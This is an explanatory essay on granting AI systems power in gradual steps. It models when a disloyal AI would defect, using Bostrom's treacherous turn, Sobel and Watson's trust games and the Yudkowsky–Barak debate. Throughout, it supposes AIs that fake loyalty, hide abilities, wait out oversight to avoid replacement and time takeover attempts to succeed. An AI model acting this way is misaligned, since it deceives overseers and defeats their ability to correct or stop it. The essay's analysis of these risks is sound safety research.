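# Gradual trust in AI and the size of each step up in power

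## What gradual trust is and why the size of each step matters

Gradual trust is the practice of giving an AI system more power in steps, with each step granted because the system behaved well at the one before. A step is the increase in the system's power between two decisions about whether to trust it. Employers have long treated new staff this way, and AI companies now describe their plans in similar terms. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes a system of checks in which "AI agency is incrementally expanded the more trust is established".

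OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example of gradual trust. During limited internal use of a model that can work on one problem for a long time, OpenAI's staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed. They paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access. Gradual trust worked here because the model misbehaved while people could still take its access away. The worry is that an AI might behave well for exactly as long as people can take its access away and then defect, meaning that it acts against the people it works for to get its own way.

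### An employee and the company's money

Suppose a small firm hires a bookkeeper. The bookkeeper starts with $200 of petty cash, moves on to paying suppliers, and after three years of clean books gets sole control of an account holding $2 million.

Suppose the owner began with a 90% belief that the bookkeeper was honest, a 5% suspicion of a careless thief who would skim any cash within reach, and a 5% suspicion of a patient thief who wants enough money to disappear and would never risk the job for $200. Three years of clean books rule out the careless thief but are no evidence against the patient one, whose books would look just as clean. The owner's confidence in the bookkeeper's honesty therefore rises from 90% to 90/95, or about 94.7%, and would stay there even after thirty years of clean books. Trusting the bookkeeper with an intermediate sum might change it, if the sum were large enough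 to tempt the patient thief and small enough that the firm would probably catch the theft and survive it. An owner who goes straight from suppliers' invoices to the $2 million skips that test.

Real fraud partly fits this pattern. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases investigated by members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). The median loss was $50,000 when the culprit had worked for the organization for less than a year and $200,000 when they had worked there for more than ten years. Ordinary employees took a median of $50,000, compared with $475,000 for owners and executives. A typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it, so many culprits were already committing fraud during part of their apparently clean record.

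The figures don't show that a long record is worthless. ACFE studied only cases of fraud and didn't count the long-serving staff who stole nothing, so no one can work out from its figures how likely a trusted employee is to steal. Accounting Today (2026) adds that people with under five years' service commit most occupational fraud, though they may also make up most of the workforce. Many human thieves evidently don't wait long to steal, and an employer who starts people on small sums will catch some of them while the losses are small.

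*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* names the AI version of this problem after King Lear, whose two elder daughters flattered him while he was deciding who would inherit and showed their contempt once they had the kingdom. The essay contrasts AI with cars. Drivers can test a new car on quiet roads, and a steering fault will probably show up there because it doesn't depend on traffic. Even Volkswagen's engines, which the company had programmed to run clean only during laboratory tests, could be checked on an ordinary road. Nobody can safely run the equivalent check on an AI, because it would mean giving the AI a real opportunity to overpower everyone and seeing what it does.

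### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this problem its usual name in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, he tells it as a story that goes roughly as follows.

1. AI systems drive cars and military robots, and sometimes cause accidents. Engineers trace the accidents to poor judgment and build smarter systems, which have fewer.
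2. People draw a lesson from the data: the smarter the AI, the safer it is.
3. Researchers test a more general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment. It cooperates, and cooperates better as its intelligence grows.
4. The researchers let it out.
5. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and starts to remake the world according to its own values.

The argument depends on the third stage. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes Bostrom's explanation that good behavior in the sandbox is useful to friendly and unfriendly AIs alike, since either kind can get further with its goals once it is out. Sandbox results therefore can't reliably distinguish the two, just as careful handling of petty cash can't reliably distinguish an honest bookkeeper from one waiting for access to larger accounts.

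Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly, and two of his variants pose problems for gradual trust. In one, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do that only by being helpful, so it helps and has nothing to hide. Later it realizes that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Inspecting its earlier conduct, or even its earlier intentions, would not have revealed a plot. In the other variant, an AI expects its makers to replace it with a successor that has similar goals. It deliberately fails in a way that reassures the engineers, who think they have learned something and so trust the successor more. A good record can therefore mislead across generations of models as well as within one.

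LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* records a 2016 objection to the idea of such a turn from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He argued that a system with limited resources should find it easier to learn human values than to fake them, because keeping lies consistent quickly gets complicated. If so, an AI with bad values would give itself away early, in what some writers call a "sordid stumble".

Muehlhauser offers a contrary case. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs that mutate, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system paused after every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Rates stayed flat for a while and then climbed. The organisms had evolved to recognize the test, whose inputs never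 changed, and to stop copying themselves while it ran. When Ofria randomized the inputs, the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some still passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and deleting the fast organisms as they ran.

That is decent evidence that something can pass a test without being safe, even if it does no planning. It is weaker evidence for the turn, because the organisms cheated as soon as cheating benefited them rather than waiting until they were strong. Ofria noticed because he could see the rates rising.

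### Capability, access and power

What an AI could get away with depends on its capability and its access. Capability is what it can do, given its training, tools and software. Access is the permissions, money, computers and people it can reach. Power means the two combined, so it can jump when either one does.

If an administrator at a law firm gives a model that drafts letters the firm's passwords and a login to the client account, the model becomes much more powerful even though the model itself hasn't changed. A similar jump happens if the old model had the passwords all along but was too clumsy to do much with them, and an overnight update replaces it with a far better one. This second kind of step is easier to miss because nobody changed a permission, and people may not have noticed that they were making a decision about trust.

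Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that between August and December 2025 its success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company also reported a "deployment overhang," meaning that the models could handle more autonomy than they were exercising. If so, AI's power can rise quickly without a new model, because people can start supervising existing models less.

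Gradual trust is about handing over trust, which is different from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they rely on an AI not to harm them badly, even though it could. They hand over decisions when the AI makes the choices, or when a human approves whatever it recommends. A programmer who specifies every feature of a product, but has an AI write code too long to check, has kept the decisions and handed over trust, since the AI could plant a security hole that no one would find. A programmer who lets an AI arrange the files in a hobby project has handed over decisions but hardly any trust. A company can therefore take a very large step in trust while people still make all the important choices.

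The line is admittedly blurry. The staff of almost any company could wreck it if they acted together, yet people don't usually describe shareholders as having handed over trust to them. Laws, concern for their careers and the difficulty of coordinating hold the staff back. It is an open question how far anything similar would hold back many copies of one AI.

### Speed and the size of a step

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. In a continuous takeoff, AI passes through every level of power between today's level and overwhelming power, while in a discontinuous takeoff it skips many of them.

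Other definitions of takeoff measure different things, and *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen. Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Katja Grace, who studies the history of technology, is the only one of the three who measures the size of a jump, which she does by counting how many years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate of progress.

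*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) builds on Grace and defines a continuous takeoff as one that roughly follows the trend of past progress. This is close to the definition above but not the same. If every new generation of models brought an enormous leap, the next enormous leap would be on trend, but it would still skip levels, and skipped levels are what matter for gradual trust.

The same essay explains that continuous progress can still be fast, using the example of generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator. In 2014 GANs produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photographic ones in color. This took only about four years, but each paper improved only a little on the one before. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* likewise counts an AI takeoff as continuous even if AI goes quickly from very powerful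 to incredibly powerful, as long as there are no sudden jumps.

So fast progress can pass through every level. Whether anyone is looking at each level is another matter, and this is where speed comes back in. If an AI's power rises smoothly at a rate $r$, and its overseers decide whether to trust it once every interval $T$, then the size of each step is

$$\Delta = r \times T.$$

Suppose an AI's power rises smoothly by ten levels a month, and the AI would attempt a betrayal and fail only within a band five levels wide. With monthly decisions about its power, each step is ten levels and can skip the band. Weekly decisions cut the step to about two and a half levels, which is too small to skip the band, even though the AI's power follows the same smooth curve.

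A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay that defends the continuous view, asked what use continuity would be if a single training run went from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. The essay's author replied that developers with fast enough monitoring could stop the run partway. Another commenter doubted this, since a disloyal AI might fake a plateau at about human level while secretly continuing to improve. The author is right that developers could stop such a run, but the safety of a smooth curve then depends on someone having built the monitoring and being willing to use it.

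At least one large developer, Google DeepMind, plans around this distinction. According to *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of its 2025 safety report, the company assumes that steady increases in computing power and research effort will not produce large, sudden jumps in general capability. It also allows that progress could accelerate until there is very little calendar time to notice a problem.

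### The claim and its two halves

The claim under test is that gradual trust can reveal whether an AI is loyal only if no step up in power takes the AI past the survivable range. This range is the levels of power at which a disloyal AI would try to defect but would probably fail.

Much AI practice relies on some version of gradual trust. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to expect a single discontinuous moment and now expects a series of ever more useful systems. It argues that, in such a world, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, though it adds that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The post drew criticism. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what "continuous" is supposed to mean. Fortune (2025)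 reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post tips the company toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

Strictly, "only if" means only that small steps are necessary. People who find the claim reassuring usually want small steps to be sufficient too, so that if every step is small, a disloyal AI will show itself while it can still be stopped. Either can be true without the other.

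The claim that gradual trust needs small steps assumes that a disloyal AI is patient and judges its own chances fairly well. If Goertzel is right that bad values are hard to conceal, disloyal AIs will stumble at low levels of power whatever the size of the later steps, and small steps are useful but not necessary. Evidence that AIs hide their aims well therefore supports the claim, and evidence that they blunder early weakens it, though a weak system's blunders may be a poor guide to a strong one's behavior. A method of reading an AI's aims directly from its inner workings would give people a reason for trust other than past conduct, so they could do without gradual trust, but it would not change whether gradual trust needs small steps.

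For small steps to be sufficient, much more has to be true. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* makes the hopeful case that people can deal with defections as they arise when each system is only slightly better than its predecessors, including those that monitor it. A failure would then look more like a bad product launch than a conquest. *Continuity Assumptions* adds that intermediate AIs will have some tendency to deceive but little skill at it, which gives researchers more than one try. But this works only if there is a range of capability in which AIs defect and people can survive it. A patient enough AI could wait through a hundred small steps and act only when it expects to win. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Boaz Barak disagree about whether small steps remove that untested moment. People also have to catch failed attempts, understand them, and respond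 without just training the AI to hide the next one. One commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* expected that even two years of warning would be wasted because competition would rule out a pause.

Measurements of how smoothly AI has improved can therefore show whether developers are meeting the necessary condition, but not whether that condition is sufficient. Showing that it is sufficient requires evidence about whether disloyal agents try early and fail, and how people respond when they catch one.

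## Formal models of when a disloyal AI would act

Whether a disloyal AI acts early or late depends on what it expects to gain, what it expects to lose if caught, and how good its position will be if it waits. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these factors combine. It assumes that the AI judges its own chances correctly.

### The threshold for defecting

Let $p$ be the AI's chance of success, $W$ the value it puts on winning, $L$ the value it puts on the outcome if it fails and people catch it, and $C$ the value it puts on continuing to cooperate. The AI defects when

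$$pW + (1-p)L > C.$$

Solving for $p$ gives a threshold, the chance of success above which trying beats cooperating:

$$p^* = \frac{C-L}{W-L}.$$

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and cooperation 20. The AI then defects only if its chance of winning is above 20%. If people make failure worth −60, this threshold rises to 50%. If they instead leave failure at 0 and make cooperation worth 60, the threshold rises to 60%. An AI that values cooperation more than winning never defects.

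A higher threshold clearly helps if the AI's power will stay the same, but the benefit is less clear if that power will keep growing. An AI that acts as soon as its chance of success reaches 20% will probably fail. One that waits for 60% behaves perfectly for longer and then probably succeeds. Penalties and rewards that delay defection without preventing it can therefore undermine the test that gradual trust relies on.

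### The survivable range

To connect the threshold to steps, suppose the AI's chance of success depends on its power $c$ like this:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c-10)}}.$$

The AI's chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, with levels measured in arbitrary units. It is 12% at level 8, 27% at level 9, 50% at level 10 and 73% at level 11. Suppose the AI tries whenever its chance of success is 20% or more, and call an attempt survivable if that chance is no higher than 50%. Solving for the level $c$ at which the chance is $p$ gives $c = 10 + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 8.6 at a chance of 20% and 10 at 50%. The AI would therefore make a survivable attempt at levels from 8.6 to 10.

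Raising a disloyal AI's power from level 8 to level 9 puts it in the range where it would act but probably fail. It behaved well at level 8 because its chance of success was too low, and at level 9 it makes an attempt that has a 73% chance of failing. Going from level 8 straight to level 11 skips this range. The AI behaves just as well at level 8, but its first attempt now has a 73% chance of succeeding.

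Steps of less than about 1.4 levels can't skip this range. Overseers who take steps of three levels without knowing where the range lies will land in it a little under half the time. Small steps also have the advantage that the AI makes its attempt nearer the bottom of the range. With steps of a tenth of a level, its chance of success at the first attempt is between 20% and 22%.

However small the steps, the AI's chance of success when it acts can't be lower than 20%, because it doesn't try below its threshold. Overseers who use this test on a disloyal AI therefore lose at least one time in five, so "survivable" overstates how safe the test is. Few people would run it if control of the world were at stake. Someone who would accept only a 1% risk has to put the top of the range at 1%, which leaves no range for an AI with a threshold of 20%.

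The range is also empty, even by the generous standard, if the AI waits until its chance of winning is above 50%. In the formula for the threshold, this happens whenever cooperation is worth more to the AI than the midpoint between the values of winning and failing. No step size helps then, because even with tiny steps the AI doesn't try until it would probably win.

The range narrows as the curve gets steeper, and would be under 0.3 levels wide if the curve were five times as steep. A commenter on Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* thinks that the range of capability in which an AI would make an attempt with an uncertain outcome is narrow and may not exist, and that a single new model could skip it. The commenter compares this to exponential processes, which die out if each round is slightly smaller than the last and explode if each is slightly larger. This analogy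 doesn't establish how wide the range really is.

### Waiting for a better chance

Besides trying now or simply cooperating, the AI can cooperate now and try later, when it is stronger. The main reason it might hurry is then the risk of losing its opportunity. Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that an AI might try with only a 10% chance of success because it expects more powerful AIs to follow and thinks this is its best opportunity.

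Suppose an AI's chance of success is 10% today and will reach 40% after $k$ steps, each of which multiplies it by the same ratio. At each step there is a chance $h$ that the developers replace the AI with one that doesn't share its goals. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the AI gets nothing from cooperating and nothing from a failed attempt. Trying now wins 10% of the time. Waiting wins only if the AI lasts through all $k$ steps and then succeeds, so it waits if

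$$(1-h)^k \times 0.4 > 0.1.$$

With a 20% risk of replacement at each step and six steps to go, the AI has a 26.2% chance of lasting to the end. If it waits, it wins 10.5% of the time, which is slightly better than its odds if it tries now. With seven steps to go, it would win only 8.4% of the time by waiting, so it acts at once. If the risk of replacement is 2% per step, the break-even point is about 69 steps.

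Stopping partway never helps in this example, because every step involves the same trade-off. The AI accepts it if the step multiplies its chance of success by more than $1/(1-h)$, which is 1.25 when the risk $h$ is 20% and about 1.02 when it is 2%.

Small steps make the range harder to skip, and they can also make waiting unattractive, because the AI has to survive more of them to get the same improvement. But this second effect occurs only if each step brings its own risk of replacement, for example because each one involves a new training run that might change the AI's goals. If the risk depends on elapsed time instead, smaller steps don't affect the AI's chance of surviving. An AI facing a 20% monthly risk of replacement during a six-month climb in power has a 26.2% chance of lasting, whether the company divides the climb into six steps or six hundred. To make waiting unattractive in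 that case, the company would have to slow the climb or replace its models more often.

Provoking an early attempt is a gamble because an AI that acts now still wins 10% of the time, but it can be a good gamble. With ten steps to go and a 2% risk at each, the AI prefers to wait and ends up winning about 33% of the time. If overseers could somehow make it act now, they would cut their risk by more than two thirds, and nine times out of ten they would catch it and could study what it did. If they happen to replace a waiting AI before it acts, they learn much less because they see no attempt, and the replacement may be disloyal too.

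These results are sensitive to $h$, which includes only the risk of replacement by an AI with different goals. This risk is small if each model cares about the same outcomes as its predecessor, but writers disagree about whether AIs would wait on behalf of their successors.

### Cutting access to offset a jump in capability

A developer can't control exactly how capable a training run will make a model, but it can choose what the finished model has access to. Since power depends on both capability and access, restricting access can keep the step up in power small even when capability jumps.

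Suppose, for simplicity, that power is capability plus access, on the same scale as before. A model with capability 5 and access 3 has power 8. Its successor has capability 8, so with the same access it would have power 11, which is past the survivable range. If the company cuts the new model's access from 3 to 1 before switching it on, its power is 9 and its chance of success is 27%. Power then rises by only one level, even though capability rises by three. The company can then restore access a little at a time. OpenAI did something similar when it paused its long-running model and later brought it back with limited access.

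An AI that expects to regain access has a reason to wait, though. With the same 20% risk of replacement per step, consider an AI that cares only about winning. If the company restores access half a level at a time, the AI's chance of success rises from 27% to 38% and then to 50%. Each step multiplies that chance by more than 1.25, which is enough to outweigh the risk of replacement, so the AI waits through both before acting. If the company restores a quarter of a level at a time, the next step raises the chance only from 27% to 32%, and the AI acts immediately. Overseers therefore have to plan how they will restore access as well as how much to cut.

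Cutting access helps only up to a point. In the example, a model with capability 11 would be past the range even with no access, and a model with no access is not much use. Simply adding capability and access also makes the overseers' position look safer than it is, because a very capable AI might gain access the overseers didn't give it, by hacking into a system or persuading someone to help.

### One percentage point a day

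A commenter on Barak's essay worked through a similar model and its practical difficulties, building on a remark by the AI researcher Nina Panickssery that an AI's attempt to take over could be more or less likely to succeed. In the commenter's version, the chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI tries to take over once it believes the chance has reached some threshold, say 23%. Everything looks fine for 22 days. On day 23 the AI commits fully, and people can no longer experiment and correct their mistakes.

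The commenter then imagined a very cautious company that tries every day to fool a copy of the AI into overestimating its chance of success. If the company can raise the AI's estimate by five percentage points without raising its real chance, the AI acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. If the company contains it, researchers can study a disloyal AI. The trick lowers the bottom of the survivable range, which widens the range without making any step smaller.

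The commenter was far from sure that it would work. Nobody knows how an AI would decide. It might try a little when its chance of success is low and harder as the chance rises, rather than wait for a threshold. That would be a poor strategy for the AI but lucky for everyone else. If it does use a threshold, nobody knows where it is. With a 99% threshold, the five-point trick would lead the AI to make an attempt when its real chance is 94%.

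To check that the trick is working, the company would also need to know what the AI believes. The commenter put the odds of being able to read an AI's beliefs that well at about even. Estimating the real chance is hard too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all recently said they were unsure whether their models might give unskilled people significant help with biological and similar weapons. The commenter expected experts to be just as unsure, and to disagree, about whether an AI could escape or take over.

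It's unclear whether each further experiment would carry another 18% risk, but if it did, three experiments would carry a combined risk of 45%. It's also not obvious what researchers should do with the AI once they have caught it. They might only move its threshold up by a few days.

Barak objected that the model assumes an AI that cares only about escaping and taking over. He expects a disloyal AI to pursue hidden goals in smaller ways too, and expects people to notice. He also objected to treating AI as a single entity. With many copies running, and several companies releasing similar models, people would detect some attempts even if every copy calculated its chances correctly.

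Copies can help the AI as well as its overseers. If ten copies each made a separate attempt with an 18% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly fail, but there would also be an 86% chance that at least one succeeded. Copies help the overseers most if they act one at a time, so that the first failure gives warning of the rest. Barak's point about smaller goals seems stronger the more an AI can achieve them without giving up its chance at the big one.

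### Sobel's enemy who tells the truth

Economists have studied people who face that trade-off. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Joel Sobel modeled someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions.

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, describe two versions of Sobel's model. In one, a sender gives a receiver information in each round. The sender may be a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, and the receiver doesn't know which. The stakes of each round are drawn at random, so neither player controls them.

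The enemy tells the truth while the stakes are low, because it gives up little by being honest and gains credibility. Once the stakes are high enough, it lies and exploits that credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the usual pattern in these models as early trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys trust from then on.

A simpler case than Sobel's shows how selective an enemy can be. Suppose the stakes in each round are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the enemy loses nothing by being honest, and the receiver believes the sender until the first lie. The enemy can then profit from only one lie. In the last round, it should lie whatever the stakes are, and they average 50. With one round still to come, it should therefore lie only if the current stakes are above 50. The cutoff rises to 62.5 with two rounds to come, about 78 with five, and about 86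 with ten.

Honesty at stakes of 40 is no evidence of friendship when many rounds remain, however often the sender repeats it, while honesty at stakes of 95 is strong evidence. Because the stakes are drawn at random, a very tempting round may come first, before the receiver has learned anything. An AI agent that works for thousands of customers is in a somewhat similar position, since most tasks offer it nothing worth taking but an occasional one might.

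Sobel's other version is closer to gradual trust. One player chooses the size of a loan, and the other, who may be a friend or an enemy, either invests the money or defaults. The loans grow gradually, but the model alone doesn't determine how fast they can grow before an enemy would rather invest the current loan and wait for a bigger one.

### Watson on how fast stakes may rise

Joel Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (working paper 1999, published 2002) both examine how quickly partners raise the stakes. Watson gives arms treaties as an example. A huge agreement made quickly would be disastrous for a country that kept its side while the other cheated, so countries generally agree in phases. A partner with no interest in lasting cooperation may then cheat early, while the stakes are low.

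Watson's models have two partners, each unsure whether the other is good or bad. A good partner would cooperate indefinitely if both knew that both were good, and a bad one will betray sooner or later. A schedule sets the stakes at every moment in continuous time, and either partner can betray at any point. Watson found that two good partners can always build lasting cooperation if the stakes start small enough, however suspicious the partners are at first.

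Hua and Watson's later model has only one party whose loyalty is in doubt, so it is closer to the case of an overseer and an AI, and its arithmetic is easier to follow. In each period, a manager sets the stakes $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the worker cooperates, both get $\alpha$ and the relationship continues. If the worker betrays the manager, the worker gains $\alpha x$, the manager loses $\alpha c$, and the relationship ends. Only the worker knows $x$, the gain from betrayal per unit of stakes.

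The worker values a gain next period only $\delta$ times as much as the same gain now. In the numerical example, $\delta$ is about 0.905, which makes cooperating forever at full stakes worth about 10.5. A worker is good if its $x$ is below that value and bad if its $x$ is above it.

Suppose a bad worker with $x = 30$ faces stakes of 0.1. Betraying now yields 3. If the stakes will rise to 0.12 next period, waiting yields 0.1 in pay and then a betrayal worth about 3.26 today, so the worker waits. If the stakes will rise only to 0.102, waiting yields about 2.87 in total, and the worker betrays now. The two options are equal when

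$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{next}}}{\alpha_{\text{now}}} = \frac{x-1}{\delta x},$$

which for this worker means a rise of 6.8%. For a worker with $x = 20$ it is 5%, and for one with $x = 11.5$ it is only 0.9%. Greedier workers give in sooner because their pay for cooperating is small compared with the prize they are putting off.

In Hua and Watson's example, about 38% of workers are good, and the bad workers' gains are spread evenly between 11.5 and 30. With the same workers and the same initial suspicion from the manager, when the bad workers betray depends only on the schedule of stakes. On one schedule they all betray in the first period, while on another none betrays until the stakes reach their maximum in period 30.

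But a slow schedule exposes bad workers only if the manager can commit to it. If every bad worker betrays in the first period, the manager knows by the second that the remaining worker is good and has every reason to raise the stakes to their full level immediately. Bad workers can anticipate this, so they behave in the first period and wait for the full stakes. An AI company that would speed up as soon as its model passed the early tests has the same problem, even if it sincerely plans to go slowly.

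This explains why good and bad partners separate quickly in one of Watson's two papers, where they can commit to the best schedule, and more slowly in the other, where they can renegotiate along the way. In Hua and Watson's version with renegotiation, the greediest workers betray first. The stakes rise as the remaining workers look more trustworthy, and reach their maximum once the last bad worker has gone.

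Hua and Watson also come close to proving the "only if" half of the claim about gradual trust. If the manager could choose only zero or full stakes, and good workers were rare enough, no cooperation would be possible. This result doesn't cover a manager who is already confident that the worker is good. That manager might reasonably go straight to full stakes, but would learn whether the confidence was justified only by taking the risk.

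Rising stakes can also keep a biased party cooperating for a while, instead of exposing the bias at the start. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an adviser informing a decision-maker who may have hidden aims. Even a biased decision-maker is worth working with at first, so the stakes rise at a rate that leaves such a decision-maker indifferent, in every round, between acting well and acting on the bias. The greater the conflict of interest, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. A company might get useful work out of a disloyal AI in the same way, but much of the AI's good behavior would be poor evidence of loyalty, because it would be motivated by the promise of larger opportunities later.

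### Where an AI breaks the assumptions

Watson's bad partner is impatient, and the worker in the later version gains something by cooperating. A disloyal AI may not mind waiting and may get nothing it values from cooperating. Without a reward for cooperating, the stakes can grow by at most a factor of $1/\delta$ per step before the AI prefers to wait. If its only reason to hurry is the risk $h$ of being replaced at each step, then $\delta = 1-h$, which gives the same limit as waiting for a better chance of success. At a 2% risk per step, a rise of slightly more than 2% is enough to keep the AI waiting, and at zero risk any rise is enough.

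The manager also chooses the stakes and knows what they are. A developer knows what access it has granted but may misjudge what a new AI can do with it, and a disloyal AI has a reason to encourage that mistake. Bils and colleagues study a spy who avoids acting on information to appear ignorant, which leads the target to act more openly. An AI that hid its abilities could similarly lead people to underestimate how much power they were giving it at each step.

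In these models of betrayal, the cheater always succeeds and the victim always notices, but real attempts can fail, and successful ones can go unnoticed. People may also mistake incompetence for disloyalty, or the reverse. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models people delegating work to AI, allows for this by letting its AI agent vary in both honesty and ability. The agent earns an immediate reward when people delegate to it, and must weigh this against its future reputation.

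The worker is a single person whose motives never change, but AI companies run many copies of a model and then replace it with another, so a clean record may belong to a system that no longer exists. An AI's motives can also change. Bostrom's example of an AI that served its sponsor faithfully until it thought of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would count as good in early rounds and bad in later ones, and a manager who had stopped testing would miss the change.

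The size of the loss may matter most. Hua and Watson's equations, in the case where renegotiation is possible and the periods are very short, give the stakes at which the manager should start:

$$\alpha_0 = q^{\,rc+1},$$

where $q$ is the manager's initial confidence that the worker is good and $r$ is the rate at which both of them discount the future. Suppose $q$ is 90% and $r$ is 10% a year. If a betrayal costs as much as one year of cooperation at the same stakes is worth, the manager should start at 89% of full stakes. If it costs as much as a thousand years of cooperation, the manager should start at about one 40,000th of full stakes. The stakes can't rise faster than about 10% a year without making every bad worker wait, so reaching the maximum would take more than a century. As the possible loss grows without limit, the safe starting point shrinks toward zero.

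## Whether small steps remove the untested moment

Almost no stake is safe when a failed test could mean losing everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute start from this difficulty in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into two periods. In the first, no AI is strong enough to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. In the second, an AI that tried would succeed, so it must never try. Developers have to test in the first period and rely on the results in the second. Alignment, the work of giving an AI aims that people would endorse, therefore has to carry over from AIs that could not overpower humanity to AIs that could.

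### Bob, the mock dictator

In material that accompanies the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone considering making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country. As a trial, Bob first serves as mock dictator of a town. If he abuses that job, the townspeople can beat him up and deny him the real one. As the real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament and "oversee" the next election. A man who would do that has good reason to behave well in the smaller job, as the patient bookkeeper did.

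Yudkowsky and Soares think AI has no equivalent of the intermediate sum that might expose the bookkeeper. Either the AI sees no realistic way to win, and its good behavior is like Bob's in the town, or it does see one, and the trial is already the real situation. In effect, they claim that the survivable range is empty or too narrow to rely on.

Researchers might get around the problem in two ways. They might learn to understand an AI's thinking well enough to predict what it would do with a real opportunity, or they might fake an opportunity so well that the AI takes it. Both depend on a theory of how the AI's thinking in the laboratory relates to its thinking when the opportunity is real, and people can fully test that theory only by giving the AI the opportunity. The theory also has to stay accurate as the AI changes, because its thinking may alter a great deal as it becomes smarter, and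 it may design successors that work differently inside.

Success on the first try is still possible. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the designers of space probes, who sometimes succeed even though they mostly can't repair a probe after launch. But Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers lack the strong theories and reliable tools that those designers had.

### What gradual progress leaves unchanged

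Several reviewers thought the book depended on a sudden leap in AI ability. The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects their objections ("FOOM" is slang for an explosive rise in AI ability). The blogger Scott Alexander thought that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a single AI waking up and becoming dangerous too fast for anyone to notice. Clara Collier argued that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people get more than one attempt.

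Yudkowsky denies that his argument needs a sudden leap in AI's power. In a comment on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he described a gap between failures that people can observe and learn from and failures that kill the observers. He wrote that moving continuously from one to the other "does not change the need to generalize across them".

Yudkowsky had made the same point earlier with a story about a city that raises a dragon. One day the dragon will be strong enough to defeat the army and burn the city down, but the keepers only have experience with a small one. He argued that it makes no difference whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow, or whether the city raises a hundred dragons that mature at slightly different rates, because at some point the keepers have to rely on lessons from dragons that were too weak to burn the city.

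The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, to whom Yudkowsky addressed the story, agrees that the two situations differ but doubts that much follows from the difference. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody tested it there. Every new situation differs from the test in countless ways, and anyone predicting failure has to say which difference will cause it. The philosopher Will MacAskill, whom *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes at length, borrows a related distinction from Paul Christiano. Developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but that doesn't mean they can't learn from earlier experiments and failures.

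Yudkowsky replied to Shlegeris with a hypothetical example in which two dozen things change between the AIs that can't win and the AIs that can. Attentive researchers notice early signs of twelve, and clever ones foresee another six, which leaves six. If each of those six independently had a 10% chance of defeating the safety measures, the measures would survive all six about 53% of the time. If each had a 1% chance, they would survive about 94% of the time. Nobody knows the right figures, so the example shows how the danger could arise, but not that it is large. Small steps would help most with the first twelve, because they give each problem more chances to appear in a mild form. They don't help with a change that comes only with the opportunity to win.

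Shlegeris accepts the most important part of this, that if AIs are working against their overseers, whether people observe a problem is closely tied to whether the AIs would succeed. He thinks it would be foolish to assume that AIs that stayed loyal when they couldn't seize power will stay loyal once they can. His comparison with Australia doesn't fit this case, because a machine doesn't run well in America in order to fail somewhere else. It fits honest mistakes much better, such as a model misunderstanding instructions.

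### Barak's sequence of models

Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, rewrites the story of Bob with many generations of Bobs. The first do an intern's work, later ones do a junior employee's, and later still they manage teams of other Bobs. Eventually one might become the actual mayor of a town and another run a province. For disaster to arrive without warning, every Bob before the last would have to seem perfectly helpful, hiding its intentions flawlessly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak calls this logically possible but highly unlikely.

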